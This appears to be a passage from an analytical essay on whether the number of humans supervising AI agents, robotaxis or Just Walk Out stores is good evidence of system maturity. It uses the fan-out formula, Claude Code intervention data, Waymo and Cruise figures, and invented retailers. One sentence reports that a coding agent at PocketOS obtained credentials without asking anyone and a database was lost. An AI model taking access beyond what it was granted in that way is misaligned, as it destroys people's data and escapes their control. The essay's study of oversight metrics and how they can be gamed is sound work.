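agents per person = (unattended time + attention time) ÷ attention time.

Suppose a refund agent needs one minute of an employee's attention after every 19 minutes of work. It takes up 1/20 of her time, so she can supervise 20 agents.

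Suppose the vendor switches off half of the agent's questions, so that it runs for 39 minutes between requests. The formula gives (39 + 1) ÷ 1 = 40. The vendor can truthfully advertise that one employee supervises 40 agents, but the agent is no more reliable. In an eight-hour day, each agent now asks 12 questions instead of 24, so across 40 agents, 480 questions a day go unanswered. If the agents guess wrongly on one in ten, they make 48 extra wrong decisions a day.

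Careless review raises the fan-out even more. If the employee approves each request in five seconds instead of a minute, the fan-out for the original 19-minute agent is 229.

Olsen and Goodrich recognise some of these problems, noting that slowing a robot down lets people ignore it for longer without helping it do the job. They also count re-engineering as a form of interaction, because engineers may have spent far longer reprogramming a robot before it could run alone for long periods. If the vendor's engineers spend one minute on the refund agent for every minute the employee does, the 20 agents need two people rather than one.

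In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide attention time into four parts: checking all the robots to choose which needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Choosing and remembering take longer as the number of robots grows. An employee who needs one minute for each agent when she oversees five agents may need two minutes for each when she oversees 20, which would cut her fan-out to about ten.

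Their early measurements of unattended time were also too high. They placed simulated robots at random points and timed how long each could make progress alone. Actual users stepped in sooner, because they saw robots heading for dead ends or didn't trust them with longer tasks. A vendor that measures how long its agent can run in an empty test environment may overestimate its fan-out for the same reason.

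More agents may not get more done either. Olsen and Wood describe a plateau where the operator has no attention left, so extra robots add nothing and may make things worse. Work can also run out before the operator's attention does. At 10,000 requests a month, the retailer receives about 14 an hour on average, so most of 40 agents would sit idle, improving the human-to-agent ratio but not the service.

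The formula also assumes that no two agents need attention at once. If both times vary randomly around their averages, each agent waits an average of about three minutes for its one minute of attention when an employee has 20 agents, and about a minute and a half when the employee has 15.

At full capacity, she would also make a decision every minute and reach her fiftieth in less than an hour. By their fiftieth decision, the testers in Anthropic's study of 1,053 people were stopping only about 5% of dangerous commands. Fan-out is useful for planning how many people to hire, but planners should treat it as an upper limit on how many agents one person can oversee.

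### When interventions fell and results improved

The best case for treating fewer interventions as a sign of maturity comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in each of their Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the coding agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled.

The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average across all sessions. A Claude model also judged how hard each task was and whether it succeeded. The staff may have become better at writing instructions during those months, which would improve both figures without any change in the agent. Even so, the fall in interventions is much more convincing alongside the success rate than alone.

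Data from Claude Code's wider user base are harder to interpret. As described earlier, experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, so they seem to give the agent more freedom than newcomers do if measured by approvals, but less if measured by interruptions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they monitor the agent more closely, and also because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

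Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% their requirements had changed. At least 19% of interruptions, the last three groups combined, reflected a change in what the user wanted from the agent rather than a mistake it had made.

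Claude's pauses have mixed causes too. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 12% of stops were to ask for missing credentials or access. A company that narrows its agent's permissions will probably see more of these requests, even though the agent has become safer to use. The agent at PocketOS solved a credentials problem without asking anyone, and the database was lost. Judged by the number of interventions, that session would have looked highly autonomous until the loss.

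As noted earlier, human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. A company that moves its agent to harder work could therefore report less human involvement even as mistakes become more likely.

The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per minute. Experienced users interrupted in 9% of turns, against 5% for newcomers, but if the experienced users' turns lasted twice as long as the newcomers', they would have interrupted less often per minute.

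Long unattended runs are also not typical of ordinary use. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and changes to the product contributed to it.

None of these counts measures how much time people spend with the agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. That figure doesn't separate supervising the agent from other work, but a developer who spends half her working week with it is still involved, even if she seldom clicks "approve".

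Counts of human involvement can differ widely even within one company, as they do at Google. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), agents write most of the company's production code, but people must review code changes before submission. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

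Someone could therefore describe Google's programming as mostly automated, 88% dependent on people's contributions, or subject to human review throughout. Company policy requires the reviews, so their number would stay the same even if the agents stopped making mistakes.

### The people behind robotaxis

Robotaxis are taxis that drive themselves. When a car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it can contact a remote assistant, a person who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and sends advice. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars.

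The figure counts people on duty rather than people employed. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Seventy seats therefore require about 294 people, or one for every ten cars, before allowing for holidays.

Remote assistants' time per ride is a more useful measure, and it can be calculated from Waymo's other figures. Seventy people on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. That is at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Waymo's cars clearly do most of the driving without advice, but the average doesn't show how often they need it or what would happen if nobody answered.

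The ratio also leaves out most of the staff. Waymo employs or pays for mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who respond to vehicles on the street. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) presents a depot worker's account of the labour behind the cars, including cleaning up what passengers leave on the back seat. A taxi driver would otherwise do some of this work. The number of these workers is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, but it matters a great deal when estimating how many jobs the service replaces.

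In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistants step in, and all seven refused to say. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* only that the frequency "varies" for Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility replied that companies don't measure the rate in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how its system performs. It said that the rate per mile had fallen over time, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers.

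These objections are partly right. A car programmed to request help early, while continuing to work on the problem itself, will make more requests than one that does so only when stuck. The remote assistants' job also differs between companies. Waymo's assistants respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously, whereas Zoox's staff monitor the fleet. Tesla's assistants can take control of a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Motional usually has a person supervising inside the vehicle, who would not appear in a count of remote assistants.

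A number that is hard to compare between companies can still be useful to a regulator who follows one company over time. Companies could publish it with a definition, and count simple questions separately from advice that changes the car's path. Motional has said that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. That suggests its cars have improved at driving round obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, a regulator can't tell whether they need less help overall.

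In its reply, Zoox says it may add remote staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available when its remote staff are stretched. The fleet therefore depends on human capacity even though no human drives the cars. The retailer could similarly ask how many requests its agent could handle safely if half of the supervisors were ill.

Interventions also do not always improve the outcome. Markey's office describes an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. In a simple tally of interventions, that advice would count the same as advice that prevented a crash.

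Crash rates are better evidence of whether the cars are safe. Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. By August, the company said its rate of serious crashes was one-sixteenth that of human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026).

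The same article reported that Waymo's first cars in Munich would not drive themselves. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars encountering situations they were not prepared for as the service spread to 15 US cities. Using more people in a new city is a reasonable response to unfamiliar conditions, but a company that treated its human-to-vehicle ratio as a target would have a reason not to do so.

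The rate at which cars request help also depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. If its cars requested help once every 100 miles, that would be about one request for every 50 miles with a passenger. If empty cars mostly wait on quiet streets or drive easy routes, including their miles would also lower the rate without any improvement in the driving.

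### Cruise in 2023

The best-known dispute about such figures involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

Those ratios differ by a factor of at least 22, but both could be correct because the newspaper's figure covered operations staff in general, while Cruise's covered only remote assistants. Readers who saw the larger number could conclude that people were secretly driving the cars, but neither figure showed that.

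Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. By the fan-out formula, one person could support 25 to 50 cars. Cruise assigned fewer cars to each assistant, which left spare time for when many cars needed help at once. A company trying to look more autonomous could have removed that spare time by assigning more cars to each assistant, without changing the software.

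The figures for workers per car also would not have revealed the two failures that took Cruise's cars off the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The car had not correctly identified where the pedestrian was, and Cruise had not given regulators a full account.

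### Just Walk Out and hidden labour

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers leave a store without stopping at a checkout. Cameras and sensors track what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In 2024, The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's internal target of 50.

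Amazon disputed this account. It said the workers' main job was to label video to improve the software, and that they checked only a small minority of shopping visits, when the system could not confidently determine the purchases.

Part of the disagreement is about what the workers were doing. A worker watching a video might be deciding what a shopper owes, or she might be labeling it after the system has calculated the bill, to help train a later version. Both jobs cost money, but only the first shows that the current system can't do the task alone. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 700 belonged to each group without records of when the reviews took place and whether they changed bills.

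A buyer can ask a vendor what would happen if all its workers went home for a day. If the agent stopped settling claims within minutes, those workers are part of its operation. If it continued as normal but improved more slowly, they are mainly training it. The answer also affects privacy, because customers may not expect a contractor in another country to look at photos of their kitchens.

Customers do some of the hidden work. If 300 customers a month each spend 20 minutes disputing the refund agent's decisions, they do 100 hours of unpaid checking. The retailer could reduce its headcount by making complaints harder to resolve, but this would shift work to customers, whose time doesn't appear in its accounts.

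### Four tests of a count

The number of humans in the loop is good evidence of maturity if it meets four conditions. It should track the system's reliability, and little else should affect it. A company should not be able to improve the number without improving the system, and a rise or fall should have one clear meaning.

| Count | Does it track reliability? | What else moves it? | How could a company game it? | What could a fall mean? |
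|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | Weakly | Workload, wages and the law | Move the work to a supplier | A better agent, or fewer people to notice failures |
| Human-to-agent ratio | Weakly | Idle agents and the length of each run | Run spare copies, or switch off questions | Better use of attention, or overloaded staff |
| Approvals per task | Hardly | Default settings and users' experience | Change one setting | Justified trust, or abandoned checks |
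| Interventions per task | Sometimes | Difficulty, permissions and reviewers' attention | Redefine an intervention | Fewer errors, or fewer errors that anyone notices |

None of the counts passes all four tests. Interventions per task comes closest, because mistakes cause some interventions. It works best as a trend within one deployment, if the tasks, permissions and rules for stepping in stay the same. A comparison between two vendors usually meets none of these conditions. Anthropic's internal figures partly meet them and come with a separate measure of success.

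Extreme values can still be informative. If employees take over from the agent on 90 of every 100 requests, the agent is not doing the job alone. If a company has nobody who can stop its agent, its oversight is poor however reliable the agent is. Between these extremes, a buyer needs other evidence.

### What to report alongside the headcount

The retailer could publish its headcount alongside a few measures of both the agent and the organisation. Two invented retailers, Alder and Birch, each have three full-time employees supervising ten refund agents and receive 10,000 requests a month, with the same share of difficult ones.

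| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| People and agents | 3 people, 10 agents | 3 people, 10 agents |
| Requests a month, and difficult share | 10,000, 10% | 10,000, 10% |
| Approvals per 100 requests | 6 | 300 |
| Interventions per 100 requests | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Human time per 100 requests, including suppliers' staff | 288 minutes | 408 minutes |
| Wrong decisions that reach customers | 0.7% | 2.7% |
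| Planted errors that reviewers stop | 50% | 10% |
| Time to stop all payments in the latest drill | 30 minutes | Never tested |
| Most the agents can pay out before they stop | $1,500 | Unknown |
| Usual time to correct a wrong decision | 3 days | 24 days |

Birch's employees approve every decision, every email and every change to a customer's record. That makes 30,000 approvals a month, or one every 58 seconds. At that speed, they stop only 30 of the agents' 300 wrong decisions, and the other 270 reach customers. They also block ten correct decisions, for a total of 40 interventions. Birch's vendor also uses contractors for 200 hours a month to interpret unclear photos, and they don't appear in Birch's headcount.

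Alder's agents hand 400 requests to employees and make 100 wrong decisions on the rest. The employees review the 600 largest and most difficult payments, which include 60 of those errors, and stop 30 of them. They also block ten correct decisions. Counting the 400 requests handed to them, the employees intervene 440 times, and 70 wrong decisions still reach customers.

Birch lets through almost four times as many wrong decisions, and nobody there knows whether the stop button works. Someone who believes that more human involvement is more responsible might still choose Birch, because its employees approve 50 times as many actions per request. Judging an agent's maturity by how few interventions it has would also favor Birch.

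Reporting the measures together also makes them harder to game. If Alder stopped its agents from asking questions, interventions would fall, but more wrong decisions would probably reach customers. If its employees approved requests faster, human time would fall, but so would the number of planted errors they stopped. Moving reviewers to a supplier would reduce the headcount but not the total human time. These checks work only if someone independent chooses which requests to audit and plants the errors, since a company could otherwise pick easy ones.

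The set costs money to produce. Auditing 1,000 random requests at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which may be too much for a small shop with one agent. It could audit fewer requests and accept a less certain estimate of the error rate, but it should still test the stop button and count its supplier's staff.

If Birch dismissed all three employees, its ratio of people to agents would fall to zero, but the agents would be no more reliable. Wrong decisions reaching customers would rise only from 270 to 300 a month, because the approvals were catching so few. At $60 each, the extra 30 would cost about $1,800, while the company would save $14,400 in wages at $30 an hour. However, nobody would be left to stop the agents. Birch would do better to keep the employees and have them review the 600 largest and most difficult requests for six minutes each. That would take 60 of their 480 hours a month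 and leave the rest for answering the agents' questions, auditing decisions, correcting mistakes and testing the stop button.
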